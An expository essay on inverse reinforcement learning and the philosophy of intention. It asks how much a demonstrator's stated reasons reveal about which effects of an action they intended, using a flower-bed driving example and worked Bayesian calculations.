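# Stated reasons as evidence of which effects a demonstrator intended

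## What an action shows and what its explanation might add

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods in which a machine learns a task, or what someone wants, by watching a person act. The machine can observe what the person did and what resulted, but not which results the person wanted and which they merely put up with. People can often say why they acted, so their stated reasons are an obvious place to look for this information. How far a learner should rely on those reasons is a question for machine learning, the philosophy of intention, and the psychology of how well people know their own motives.

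Suppose a person steers a delivery cart across a flower bed because the way round is slower, and a machine watches to learn how to make deliveries itself. Its recording shows that the parcel arrived early and the flowers were flattened. It doesn't show whether the person wanted to flatten the flowers, disliked doing it but went ahead anyway, didn't care, or was watching the parcel and never saw the bed, because the wheel tracks would be the same in each case. The machine needs that information to decide what to do in the next garden, where the bed and the detour are different.

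### From actions to weights

The drive across the bed is a demonstration: an action, or course of action, that a person (the demonstrator) performs and a learner receives as an example. The learner describes each outcome by its features, which are measurable aspects such as minutes taken or flowers crushed. A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes. In most of this literature it is a weighted sum:

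reward = (weight on minutes × minutes taken) + (weight on flowers × flowers crushed)

A weight is positive if the person wants more of the feature, negative if they want less of it, and zero if they don't care. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the weights from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour roughly maximises the reward. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, considered using IRL to acquire a skill from someone who has it and to find out what a natural system is optimising.

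People may be unable to say how much weight they give each consideration, even when they act competently. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving. A driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but neither believed he could write down the weights with any confidence. They add that a reward may be easy to state in English ("personal happiness") and still be hard to express in features a machine can compute. This is only an anecdote, but it distinguishes what a person might report about their goal from what they might report about how much each consideration counted.

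IRL also has to allow for mistakes, because people do not always take the best option. The usual assumption is that they take better options more often. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make the probability of choosing an option proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is how reliably the person picks what is best for them. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. At β = 1 an option with one unit more reward is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen, and at very large β the person practically never errs. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula by assuming only that the person's choices fall short of the best by a given amount on average.

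This works rather well for prediction on real data. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and turns of each kind. The fitted weights give every kind of turn and road a penalty in seconds. On trips held back for testing, the routes predicted from those penalties shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took, against 72% for a model that always picks the fastest road. But the penalty for a left turn doesn't show whether drivers dislike turning left, dislike the wait, or think the turn dangerous. The reason hardly matters for predicting routes in Pittsburgh, but it would matter in a city where left turns have their own traffic light.

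### What the action leaves open

Suppose the person with the cart had just two options, going across or going round. Going across crushes flowers but saves minutes. If they went across and this was roughly the best choice by their own standards, they probably don't mind the crushed flowers more than the extra minutes. One crossing rules out nothing more than that, so they might still like crushed flowers, dislike them a little or not care. What a choice reveals depends on the alternatives. In a similar example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot can cross a rug or go round it. A person's preference for the path round the rug eliminates every reward function on which crossing it is good, but gives no information about whether reaching the destination is good, because both paths reach it.

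This ambiguity exists for any demonstration. Ziebart and colleagues point out that if all reward weights are zero, every behaviour is optimal, so no demonstration can rule out that reward function by optimality alone. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still introduces inverse reinforcement learning as an ill-posed problem for this kind of reason.

More demonstrations resolve some of the ambiguity. Someone who drives around the flowers whenever the detour is short evidently cares about them, and someone who goes out of their way to hit flower beds evidently does not. Inattention is harder to tell from indifference. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table. The path passes a laptop, sometimes closely and sometimes not. Either the person does not care about the laptop, or they do care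 but were busy keeping the cup upright. In their model, each feature has a weight and a number for how much attention the demonstrator paid to it, and only the product of the two affects the probability of a path. Either factor can make the product close to zero, and more demonstrations from the same distracted person will not show which one did.

Their remedy is to have the robot name the feature it is unsure about and ask the person to demonstrate again with that feature in mind. The person then gives a better demonstration, but not a reason for the earlier one.

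A learner that stays in the same garden doesn't need to know which effects the demonstrator intended. Abbeel and Ng prove that if the learner's behaviour produces nearly the same feature totals as the expert's, it scores nearly as well as the expert under the true weights, whatever they are, given a bound on their size. They note that their algorithm may never recover those weights. The guarantee holds for the environment the learner trained in. In a new garden, where a few seconds' detour would spare a whole bed, two reward functions that fitted the old demonstration equally well can recommend opposite routes, so it is in new settings that asking for the demonstrator's reasons could help.

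### Five statuses of an effect

An effect of an action can relate to what the person wanted in five ways. A goal is an effect they want for its own sake. A means is an effect they bring about because it leads to a goal. A tolerated side effect is one they foresee and dislike but accept for the goal, while an indifferent side effect is one they foresee and neither want nor mind. Finally, there are effects they fail to notice.

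| Status | In the flower bed | Intended? | Weight in the reward function | What the learner should do in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The person wants the bed flat | Yes | Positive | Bring it about, even at some expense |
| Means | Flat flowers make a track for later carts | Yes | None of its own | Bring it about only where it still leads to the goal |
| Tolerated cost | The person hates the damage but is in a hurry | No | Negative | Avoid it wherever that is cheap enough |
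| Indifferent side effect | The person sees the flowers and does not care | No | Zero | Disregard it |
| Unnoticed effect | The person never sees the flowers | No | Unknown: the act is no evidence either way | Ask, or go by what people usually mind |

A learner that fits weights to behaviour will tend to put zero in the rows for both indifferent and unnoticed effects. Zero is right for the person who saw the flowers and did not care, but it is an unsupported guess for the person who never saw them and may be horrified when they look back.

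Means are a difficult case because a person can intend an effect without valuing it in itself. On the account of intention in Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), *The Reasons that Agents Act*, a robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, although it doesn't value the beans in themselves. So if a demonstrator says "yes, I meant to do that", a learner can tell that the effect was intended, but not whether it has a positive weight. A means can even be unpleasant. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an assistant that watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health and can't stand the taste.

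They also show how bad the results of this confusion can be, using an example with three states. In the common state nothing happens, usually for a long time. An intermediate state gives a reward of −1, and a final state gives a large reward M and sends the agent back to the common state. The human wants the agent to pass through the intermediate state and collect M. If the learner wrongly assigns the intermediate state a reward of M/20, M is large, and the wait in the common state is long, then collecting M/20 at every step looks better than collecting M rarely, so the agent never leaves the intermediate state. By the human's scoring it earns −1 per step, the worst possible average. The equivalent in the cart example would be a machine that flattens flower beds even where no cart will ever cross them.

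The example is a toy, and Marklund and colleagues say that their formal definition of the confusion is probably too strict for real environments. Their result about how the error arises matters more. If people choose between short stretches of behaviour partly by what they expect to follow, but the learner assumes they choose only by the reward within each stretch, then the learner credits a means with value that belongs to the goal. IRL from whole demonstrations is partly protected because it plans ahead and can trace the appeal of a means to whatever it leads to. That protection fails if the goal is missing from the list of features, or if the machine's model of what leads to what differs from the demonstrator's. Missing features are common. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, features "inevitably miss factors the expert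 cared about".

### What people say to learners

Someone teaching a machine to drive the cart might say any of the following:

- "Go across the bed." (an instruction)
- "Well steered." (an evaluation of what the learner just did)
- "You should have gone round." (a correction)
- "I don't like crushed flowers." (a description of preferences)
- "I went across because the way round is slower." (a stated reason for the speaker's own act)

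Most research on learning from language concerns the other four and leaves out the stated reason. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) had 104 pairs of people play a game in which one player collected coloured shapes and the other, who could see what the shapes were worth, sent chat messages. Evaluations appeared in 63% of episodes, descriptions in 34% and corrections in 6%. The paper's models assign praise or blame to the features of what the learner did if the message is an evaluation, to the features of what the learner should have done if it is a correction, and to whatever feature the teacher mentions if it is a description. The models don't cover stated reasons, which could hardly arise in this game because the teacher never acts and so has nothing to explain.

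Descriptions are the closest thing to reasons, because both give direct information about the weights. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, compared descriptions with instructions in a simulated mushroom hunt. An instruction that points to the right mushroom helps most when the learner only has to choose from the patch in front of it, but a description, such as which colour is bad, helps more when the learner must later choose alone in patches the speaker has not seen. A stated reason would presumably also help in new situations, provided it is correct.

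In practice, the line between instructions and explanations blurs. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) pairs each demonstration with a short command such as "Stay away", which the prompt for its language model labels as the "user's explanation of the demonstration". The command is grammatically an instruction, but it serves as a reason because it picks out what mattered in a demonstration that could equally have been about a laptop, a table or a person sitting there.

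Still, only the stated reason is a self-report about an act the speaker has already chosen, which makes it unusually hard to check. An instruction can be unwise but not false, and a learner with a long record of the speaker's choices has some chance of catching a false description of preferences. A stated reason is a claim about what produced one particular choice, and that choice will typically fit several reasons equally well, or the learner would not have needed to be told. The speaker's aims also matter. Jeon and colleagues treat a sentence to a robot as a choice the speaker makes to get good behaviour out of it. That is reasonable for their example, "Do not go over the water", but a person explaining why they drove over somebody's tulips may have other aims, such as looking sensible.

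### How much a reason is worth

Even a perfectly honest reason may not show how a person regarded an action's other effects. Taken literally, "because the way round is slower" is about time. If it is the complete reason, crushing flowers was neither the goal nor a means to it. The person could still have disliked crushing them but accepted it, not cared, or not noticed, and each possibility calls for different behaviour in the next garden. "I hated doing it, but the way round is slower" would show that the first is true.

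How much a stated reason helps the learner depends on two things. The first is how much a true and complete reason would improve the learner's estimate of the weights beyond what the action already shows. This improvement is small where the demonstrations cover many different trade-offs and the person was paying attention, and large where they don't. The second is how often the reasons people give are true and complete. A reason can be true but incomplete, as when a person correctly says they were in a hurry but leaves out that they never liked those tulips.

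Studies tend to measure either how much a correct explanation helps a learner or how often people give one, and hold the other fixed. In the simulations of Hwang and colleagues, each artificial user has a positive, negative or zero weight on each of five features, and the command that accompanies a demonstration is generated from those same weights. The commands are sometimes vague but never wrong, so the results bear only on how much a correct explanation helps. Psychologists who compare people's stated reasons with what actually moved them measure how often those reasons are correct, usually without involving a learner. Combining the two kinds of findings takes some care, because a learner that stands to gain a lot from a true reason will also go badly wrong on a false one if it trusts both equally. If someone who does care about the flowers says "I don't care about the flowers," such a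 learner goes from being unsure about the next flower bed to driving straight over it.

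## Philosophical arguments about whether the agent's word settles what was intended

When the driver says "I went across to save time", most people would believe them, because the driver seems better placed than anyone else to know. Philosophers of action have argued about where this authority comes from and how far it extends. Some also give tests of intention precise enough for a learner to use.

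### Knowing why without looking

Much of the modern discussion goes back to Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which defines intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. "Because I was startled" may explain why someone knocked a cup off a table, but it gives a cause, not a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", but it does if they reply "for no particular reason". An action can therefore be intentional without any further purpose.

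One action has many true descriptions, and an agent's answer about whether it was intended can depend on the description. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Oedipus intentionally struck a man and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. Similarly, a driver who never saw the flowers crossed the garden intentionally but crushed the flowers unintentionally. A learner that asks "Did you mean to do that?" therefore has to specify which effect it is asking about.

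According to Anscombe, people normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, illustrates this with someone who opens the door after hearing a knock. They had to hear the knock, but they need no evidence to know that they opened the door because of it. A machine watching them can only infer their reason from evidence, which is the basic case for asking them. As Frey (2023) reads Anscombe, however, onlookers can typically see what someone intends and ask when they are unsure.

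She also says that one can always ask what a person wants something for, until they mention something that makes it desirable in their eyes, after which the question no longer makes sense. These further questions help separate means from goals, since a person can say "yes, I meant to" about either. A driver who flattened the bed on purpose might say that this makes a track, that the track is for later carts, and that those carts will arrive sooner. A learner that stopped at the first answer would value the track itself instead of the earlier arrival.

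Some answers mention no future effect. Anscombe's example is "I killed him because he killed my brother", which gives a backward-looking motive. If the driver says "I went across because he drove over mine", a learner that searches the sentence for a wanted outcome will find none, although the driver wanted the damage. Anscombe notes that such motives involve ideas of good and harm, and the learner would need those ideas to understand the answer.

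A statement can also disagree with a recording without being false. Anscombe compares a man's shopping list with a list that a detective makes while following him round the shop. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has recorded the purchases wrongly, but if the man's own list doesn't match, he may have bought the wrong things. Suppose the driver says "I was keeping to the edge of the bed" and the tracks run through the middle. The driver may have misreported the intention, or may have meant to keep to the edge and steered badly. In the second case, the learner should trust the statement over the tracks as evidence of what the driver intended.

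### The man at the pump

Anscombe tests the agent's authority about what he intended with the case of a man who pumps water into a house, knowing that it is poisoned and will kill the people inside. When someone asks why he is poisoning them, he says "I didn't care about that, I was only doing my job of pumping". Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range of answers that define intentional action. The man gives no reason for poisoning anyone, though he doesn't claim ignorance either. If he is telling the truth, he poisons them knowingly but not intentionally, and their deaths are a side effect he is indifferent to.

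Anscombe denies that the man can decide what he intends by choosing what to say. He can't make the poisoning unintentional by telling himself, as he pumps, that he only means to do his job. Speaks reconstructs one of her arguments against such interior acts, which is that any conscious episode of this kind could occur without the intention, since a person can say the same words to themselves as a joke.

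What the man says has to fit the rest of what he does and believes. If pumping isn't his job, or if he put the poison in the water himself, his answer is false however sincere he is. One general constraint, from Anscombe, is that a person who does one thing in order to bring about another can't also accept that the first will prevent or fail to produce the second. A learner could therefore rule out "to save time" as the driver's reason for going across if the driver agrees that going across won't save any time.

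These checks don't settle every case. Two men might both have the job, both be willing to pump the water regardless of what was in it, and both say they don't care about the deaths, while one is secretly delighted. We can't tell them apart by how they pump. The only direct evidence is what each man says, and the delighted one has an obvious motive to lie.

Speaks argues, against Anscombe's account, that people who deceive themselves can act intentionally while having false beliefs about why they act. He says he sees no way around this objection. If he is right, a person can answer "Why?" sincerely and still be wrong.

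### Having a reason and acting on it

Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) explains how a sincere answer about why one acted can be wrong. He holds that a reason for acting combines an attitude in favour of some kind of action, such as wanting to arrive early, with a belief that one's action is of that kind. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, quotes Davidson's central observation that someone may have a reason to do something, and do it, "and yet this reason not be the reason why he did it".

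Suppose the driver was late and knew that crossing the garden was quicker, but also had a grudge against its owner. Either reason would make sense of the crossing. Davidson holds that "I went across because I was late" is true only if the lateness caused the crossing, not merely if the driver was late and lateness would justify it. On this view, a stated reason is a claim about causes, and people can be mistaken about the causes of their own actions. He thinks mistakes are especially likely when a person has two reasons and likes one better than the other. In his example, someone poisons Charles, wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive caused the act.

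Davidson held that people usually know their own reasons without evidence, and only occasionally accept evidence that they were wrong. His argument shows that sincere error about one's reasons is possible. Finding out how common it is requires experiments, including those in which people give reasons that did not drive their choice.

Not everyone accepts that reasons are causes. In *Why are people often rational?*, Capraru thinks that Carl Ginet, George Wilson and Scott Sehon have each answered Davidson's challenge without appealing to causes. Capraru still defends the causal view because people often do what they have reason to do, which would be an astonishing coincidence if their reasons had no causal influence. The outcome of this debate matters less to a learner than one might expect, because anyone who rejects causes still has to distinguish the late driver from the resentful one. As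 long as that distinction is real, a person can give the wrong reason for what they did.

*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* comes closer to what a learner needs. It claims that Davidson's argument depends on cases where people act on one reason rather than another, and that explaining these cases requires the idea that some reasons move a person more strongly than others. His opponents can use that idea too. In a reward function, strength corresponds roughly to how much each weighted feature contributes to the choice. Someone who says "I was late" gives one reason without saying how much it contributed, and leaves out the grudge. Davidson remarks that what a person later presents as *the* reason was often one consideration among many when they acted.

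Being caused by a reason isn't enough to make a movement intentional either. Davidson later described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight and danger of holding another man on his rope, and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hand loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he didn't choose it. If he had confessed "I wanted to be rid of him", he would have truthfully reported a desire that caused the movement, but a learner that treated the slip as a demonstration would still have learned from an unintended movement.

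### Bratman's two bombers

If the agent's word can be wrong, it helps to know what else an intention produces. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Michael Bratman compares a terror bomber, who bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale, with a bomber who attacks a munitions factory knowing that civilians will die. Both expect the deaths, but only the terror bomber intends them. Bratman gives three marks of an intended effect: the agent looks for ways to achieve it, rules out plans that conflict with it, and adjusts to keep it on course.

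The terror bomber has to work out how to kill the civilians. He can't also adopt a plan that would empty the town before the raid, and he has to change his target if the civilians move. The other bomber only has to work out how to hit the factory. He could accept a plan that emptied the town first, and he keeps aiming at the factory even if the civilians move.

The search for ways to achieve an effect can show in both behaviour and speech. A driver who wants the flowers crushed might walk round the bed beforehand to find where they grow thickest, or ask somebody. But much of the searching happens silently, and a recording that begins when the cart moves will miss whatever the driver did or said beforehand.

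A camera records much less evidence of a driver ruling out conflicting plans, because rejecting a plan usually has no visible effect. An observer might see a rejection if somebody offers the driver a cart with narrower wheels and the driver refuses it. Otherwise the driver has to tell the learner which options they considered and turned down, so speech adds the most evidence here.

Adjustment shows mainly in behaviour, provided something disturbs the plan. A driver who misses the flowers and turns back to hit them wanted to hit them. One who takes the short cut but swerves around the thickest clumps probably dislikes the damage, and one who steers without regard to the flowers either doesn't mind or hasn't noticed. A record of only whether the driver went across or round would miss these differences. They may also not appear on a short, undisturbed drive, because the driver doesn't have to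 adjust anything.

None of the three marks distinguishes means from goals. The terror bomber shows all three with respect to the deaths, but he wants the deaths only for their effect on morale. He would have had no reason to fly if the enemy had surrendered that morning.

### Guaranteeing the effect another way

Ward and colleagues define an agent as having intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it guaranteed the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

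Suppose driving across the flower bed takes 4 minutes and crushes 20 flowers, while going round it takes 7 minutes and crushes none. A driver who is in a hurry and hates the damage might put a weight of −1 on each minute and −0.1 on each flower. Going across scores −4 − 2 = −6 and going round scores −7, so this driver goes across.

If going round were also guaranteed to take 4 minutes, its score would rise to −4, which is better than −6, so the driver intended to save time. If the times were unchanged but going round were also guaranteed to crush 20 flowers, its score would fall to −7 − 2 = −9, which is worse than −6, so the driver didn't intend to crush them.

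The case of a driver who wants both effects needs a further step. With a weight of +0.1 on each flower, going across scores −4 + 2 = −2. Guaranteeing only the speed raises the score for going round to −4, and guaranteeing only the crushed flowers raises it to −5, so neither is enough to match going across. Guaranteeing both raises it to −2, which is. Ward and colleagues therefore count an agent as intending a set of outcomes together, as long as no smaller part of the set would have been enough. In their example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction, and would keep her money if she got only one of these. She intends all three, but she does not intend to get the newsletter that the charity also sends her.

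Each test corresponds to a counterfactual report, a statement of what the demonstrator would have done if something had been different. The table gives the true answers for four drivers. The driver who wants only the damage gives minutes a weight of zero and each flower a weight of +0.1.

| Driver | Intended to save time? | Intended to crush the flowers? | If the way round were just as quick | If something else were going to crush the flowers anyway | If the way round took one minute longer |
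|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In a hurry, hates the damage | Yes | No | Round | Across | Round |
| In a hurry, doesn't care about the flowers | Yes | No | Either | Across | Across |
| No hurry, wants the flowers crushed | No | Yes | Across | Either | Across |
| In a hurry, wants the flowers crushed | Yes | Yes | Across | Across | Across |

Someone who crushed flowers by walking across them might say, "I would have gone round if it had been just as quick." This supports speed as the reason and counts against wanting the damage. If they said instead, "If the flowers had been doomed anyway, I wouldn't have bothered going across," that would show that they went across in order to crush them.

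The definition puts the drivers in the top two rows in the same class, since neither intended to crush the flowers. A learner still has to treat them differently, and the last column distinguishes them. If a driver can say how long a detour they would have accepted to avoid the flowers, the learner can work out how much weight they give the flowers. The driver who hates the damage would have accepted a detour of just under two minutes, because crushing 20 flowers at −0.1 each is as bad for them as a two-minute delay.

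An effect can also be welcome without being intended. Suppose the driver who wants both effects also faces a rough ride that takes 2.5 off the score for going across, bringing it to −4.5. Going round would score −4 if it were as quick, so matching the speed is enough to make it the better option, and crushing the flowers drops out of the set of intended effects. This driver would have gone across for the time alone and can truthfully say "I didn't do it to crush the flowers", but still puts a positive weight on crushing them, so a learner that took "not intended" to mean a zero or negative weight would be wrong.

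Whether an agent intended an effect depends on what the agent believed. Ward and colleagues use the philosophers' example of Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him by that act. Conversely, a driver who avoided a detour because he wrongly believed it was slow still intended to save time. A learner that tested for this intention using its own, correct map would find no time to save and might look for a worse motive. The learner could find out about the driver's mistaken belief from his stated reason.

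Ward and colleagues also give a version that needs no report, in which researchers fix the outcome and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They apply it to a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the program, it and kept going right, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. This version agrees with the one based on beliefs only if the agent acts optimally under every change of this kind and switches behaviour only for a strict gain. With people, an observer could sometimes build a faster path round the flowers and see whether the driver takes it. But nobody can rerun yesterday's drive with the flowers already certain to be destroyed, so we have to rely on the driver's report of what they would have done.

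Asking a question in words can change the answer. Ward and colleagues had GPT-4 translate instructions for making an explosive from French. When the user added that they already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Read naively, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user to make explosives. More likely, the extra sentence drew attention to what the text was about. Asking a driver "What would you have done if the flowers had been doomed anyway?" may likewise make the driver think about the flowers for the first time, and the answer will then describe what someone who had noticed them would do.

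### Describing the harm more narrowly

Suppose the man at the pump says instead that he wanted the people in the house silent, not dead. He wouldn't have pumped if they were going to be silent anyway, so he intended their silence, but he claims that their deaths were only a side effect. Philosophers use the term "closeness problem" for the difficulty that an agent can describe what they wanted so narrowly that a harm practically inseparable from it no longer counts as intended.

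Much of the interest in this problem comes from the doctrine of double effect, an ethical principle about acts with both good and bad effects. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) gives a simple version, in which such an act is permissible if the agent doesn't intend the harm, doesn't use it to achieve the good, and the good significantly outweighs the harm. If agents could satisfy the first two conditions by redescribing what they did, the doctrine would forbid very little.

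Under the definition by Ward and colleagues, the man's excuse fails only if the causal model has the right structure. Suppose that in the model the poison causes death and death causes silence. If the deaths were guaranteed without any pumping, silence would follow and he would have no reason to pump, so he intended the deaths. But if the man draws the model himself, he can have the poison cause death along one branch and silence along another. Guaranteeing the deaths then no longer guarantees silence, so the deaths count as a side effect. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from the decision through that outcome to something the agent values, and in the man's model no such path runs through the deaths.

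One reply is that his drawing is wrong because it allows someone to be dead and still talk, which is impossible. If one effect consists in another, or can't occur without it, a person who intends the first also intends the second. This principle handles the case of the man at the pump, but it can't extend to effects that are only almost certain, or Bob would have intended to destroy Alice's car. Ward and colleagues note that the wider legal notion of indirect intent does include almost certain side effects. A learner that used this notion could not distinguish the effects the driver wanted from those the driver only accepted.

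Govindarajulu and Bringsjord propose another test, which counts an effect as a mere side effect if the goal could still be achieved with the things involved in that effect removed. The man's goal is that the inhabitants fall silent, and nothing can make them silent if there are no inhabitants, so their deaths count as a means however he describes his aim. The parcel would arrive just as early without the flowers, so crushing them is a side effect. But Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their definition "far from perfect", and say that it becomes unintuitive when the goal and the harm involve the same objects. If the driver wants firm soil for a track, for example, the result depends on how the harm is worded. If the harm is "the flowers are crushed", only the flowers are removed, and the soil can still become firm. If it is "the flowers in the bed are crushed", the bed is removed too, which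 leaves no soil to make firm, so the same damage counts as a means.

One can also accept the narrow description and deny that it excuses anything. On this view, the man intended only silence, but he knew that people would die and is still answerable for their deaths. A drawback is that the distinction between intended and merely foreseen harm then matters less morally.

This last reply suits a learner best, because a learner has to predict what the person would want when one effect can occur without the other, and doesn't have to judge an act in which the two were inseparable. It can treat crushed flowers as a separate feature, whatever the driver calls the goal, and ask a question that distinguishes between the descriptions: "If you could have laid boards that firmed the soil and spared the flowers, would you have used them?" A driver who would have gone to some trouble to use the boards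 gives crushed flowers a negative weight. A driver who would have refused them even if they were free and no slower probably wanted more than firm soil.

Suppose a demonstrator drives over a flower bed and says, "I wanted the soil firm." A learner that takes this description at face value gives firm soil a positive weight and crushed flowers a weight of zero, without checking whether the demonstrator minded crushing them. It then drives over the next bed even when boards that could protect the flowers are lying beside it.

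## How much a stated reason adds, calculated

A learner that gives a stated reason some weight, but doesn't take it at face value, has to decide how far to revise its estimates. The standard way is Bayes' rule. The learner gives each possible attitude a starting probability, multiplies it by how likely the evidence would be if the driver had that attitude, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The same rule applies to a drive and to a stated reason, so we can compare how much evidence each provides.

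### The drive alone

Suppose crossing the bed saves 30 seconds, worth 3 units of reward. A crushed bed is worth +2 to a driver for whom it is a goal, 0 to one who is indifferent, and −2 to one who dislikes it but tolerates it. The learner gives these three possibilities equal prior probability. If β = 1 and there are only two routes, the driver crosses with probability 1/(1 + exp(−d)), where d is the reward for crossing minus the reward for going round.

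For the three drivers, d is 5, 3 and 1, so they cross with probabilities 0.993, 0.953 and 0.731. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 0.37 for the goal, 0.36 for indifference and 0.27 for the tolerated cost. The learner began at 0.33 for each, so it has learned almost nothing.

The drive is uninformative because 30 seconds is enough to make crossing the best choice for all three. If the driver had gone round, the probabilities would have been 0.02, 0.15 and 0.83. More crossings of the same bed help only in part. After ten, the probabilities are 0.59, 0.39 and 0.03, so the learner has nearly ruled out a driver who hates the damage but now thinks it more likely that the driver wants it.

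Even the small shift from one crossing depends on assuming that drivers sometimes make mistakes. If they always took their best option, all three would be certain to cross and the probabilities would stay at one third. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves something similar for people who are still learning to act well. An observer who assumes only that their average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks over time can learn which action they prefer in each state but, in general, nothing else about their preferences. The paper does bound the error in the inferred rewards when it assumes that people choose by the exponential rule used here.

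### Adding what the driver says

Now the driver says "I was in a hurry". Suppose a driver who wanted the flowers crushed would say this with probability 0.1, an indifferent driver with probability 0.8, and one who disliked the damage with probability 0.5. Multiplying these by the crossing probabilities and rescaling gives 0.08 for wanting the flowers crushed, 0.62 for indifference and 0.30 for dislike. The stated reason makes it unlikely that crushing the flowers was the goal, but it leaves a substantial chance that the driver disliked the damage.

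A counterfactual report does more to separate the remaining two. Suppose the driver adds, "I would have gone round if it took only 10 seconds longer." With a saving of 10 seconds, worth 1 unit, the three drivers would go round with probabilities 0.047, 0.269 and 0.731. If the learner takes these as the probabilities of the report, its probabilities for the three drivers become 0.01, 0.43 and 0.56.

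These beliefs determine how long a detour the learner would take to spare a similar bed if it maximised expected reward. If the driver really does hate the damage, the learner should accept any detour of up to 20 seconds.

| Evidence so far | Goal | Indifferent | Tolerated cost | Longest detour the learner would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 seconds |
| The drive | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.27 | None: it would give up 2 seconds to crush the bed |
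| + "I was in a hurry" | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 4 seconds |
| + "I would have gone round if it took only 10 seconds longer" | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 11 seconds |

From the drive alone, the learner infers that the demonstrator is slightly more likely to like crushed flowers than to dislike them, so it would go a little out of its way to crush some. The stated reason, "I was in a hurry", eliminates this absurd behavior. But if the next detour takes 10 seconds, the learner still drives over the flower bed until it receives the counterfactual report.

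### Where the numbers come from

Nearly everything in this example except the arithmetic is an assumption: the equal starting probabilities, the values of the time and the flowers, the reliability β, and each driver's chance of saying "I was in a hurry".

Those chances are estimates of how likely each driver is to say the sentence, not how likely it is to be true. All three drivers value the saved time, so all three could say it honestly. The figure of 0.1 rests on a guess that a driver who wanted the flowers crushed would mention that wish. That guess could be badly wrong for a driver who has a grudge and has to face the neighbour.

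The probabilities for the counterfactual report are less arbitrary, because they follow from the same choice rule as the crossing. But using them assumes that a person's report of what they would have done is exactly as reliable as an actual choice. The learner then gives the report the same weight as seeing the driver go round when the detour takes 10 seconds, which is generous because the report takes no effort to make.

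The calculation also assumes that the driver knew how long the detour was. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* treats the corresponding assumption, that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, as one of the restrictions economists use to identify preferences at all. A driver who wrongly thought the detour took two minutes would cross with almost any attitude to flowers, so the drive would be even weaker evidence.

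In principle, researchers could measure some of these probabilities. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes methods that learn how rewards lead to behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. A similar approach might work for explanations. Researchers could pay some drivers to crush flowers and others to spare them, then record how each group explains its driving. But people may explain aims they are paid to have quite differently from aims of their own, especially ones they would rather hide.

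What people say also depends on what they want the listener to do. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (2022) models a sentence as evidence about the reward through both what it states and the action it suggests. It notes that a speaker who cares only about getting correct behaviour may describe the reward inaccurately. For example, a driver training a machine might say "I can't bear to crush flowers" when they only mildly dislike it, to make the machine careful. A learner that took this literally would put too large a negative weight on flowers, though the driver may have wanted that.

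### A speaker with a stock phrase

Some people say "I was in a hurry" about almost anything. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that the driver gives reasons out of habit, and that habitual speakers use this phrase with probability 0.6 whatever their real attitude. The chance of hearing it from a driver who wanted the damage is then 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25. The same calculation gives 0.74 and 0.53 for the other two drivers.

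The resulting probabilities are about 0.19, 0.53 and 0.29. The probability that the damage was a goal is more than twice what it was when the learner trusted the speaker, and the longest detour the learner would take falls from 4 seconds to 2. The sentence is now only three times as likely to come from an indifferent driver as from one who wanted the damage, down from eight times.

Rote speech most weakens the conclusion that looked safest, because it adds the same 0.18 to every driver's chance of using the phrase. That is a small addition to 0.8 but more than doubles 0.1. Rote speech also limits how strong the phrase can be as evidence. Even if no sincere driver who wanted the damage would say it, an indifferent driver would be only about four times as likely to use it as one who wanted the damage.

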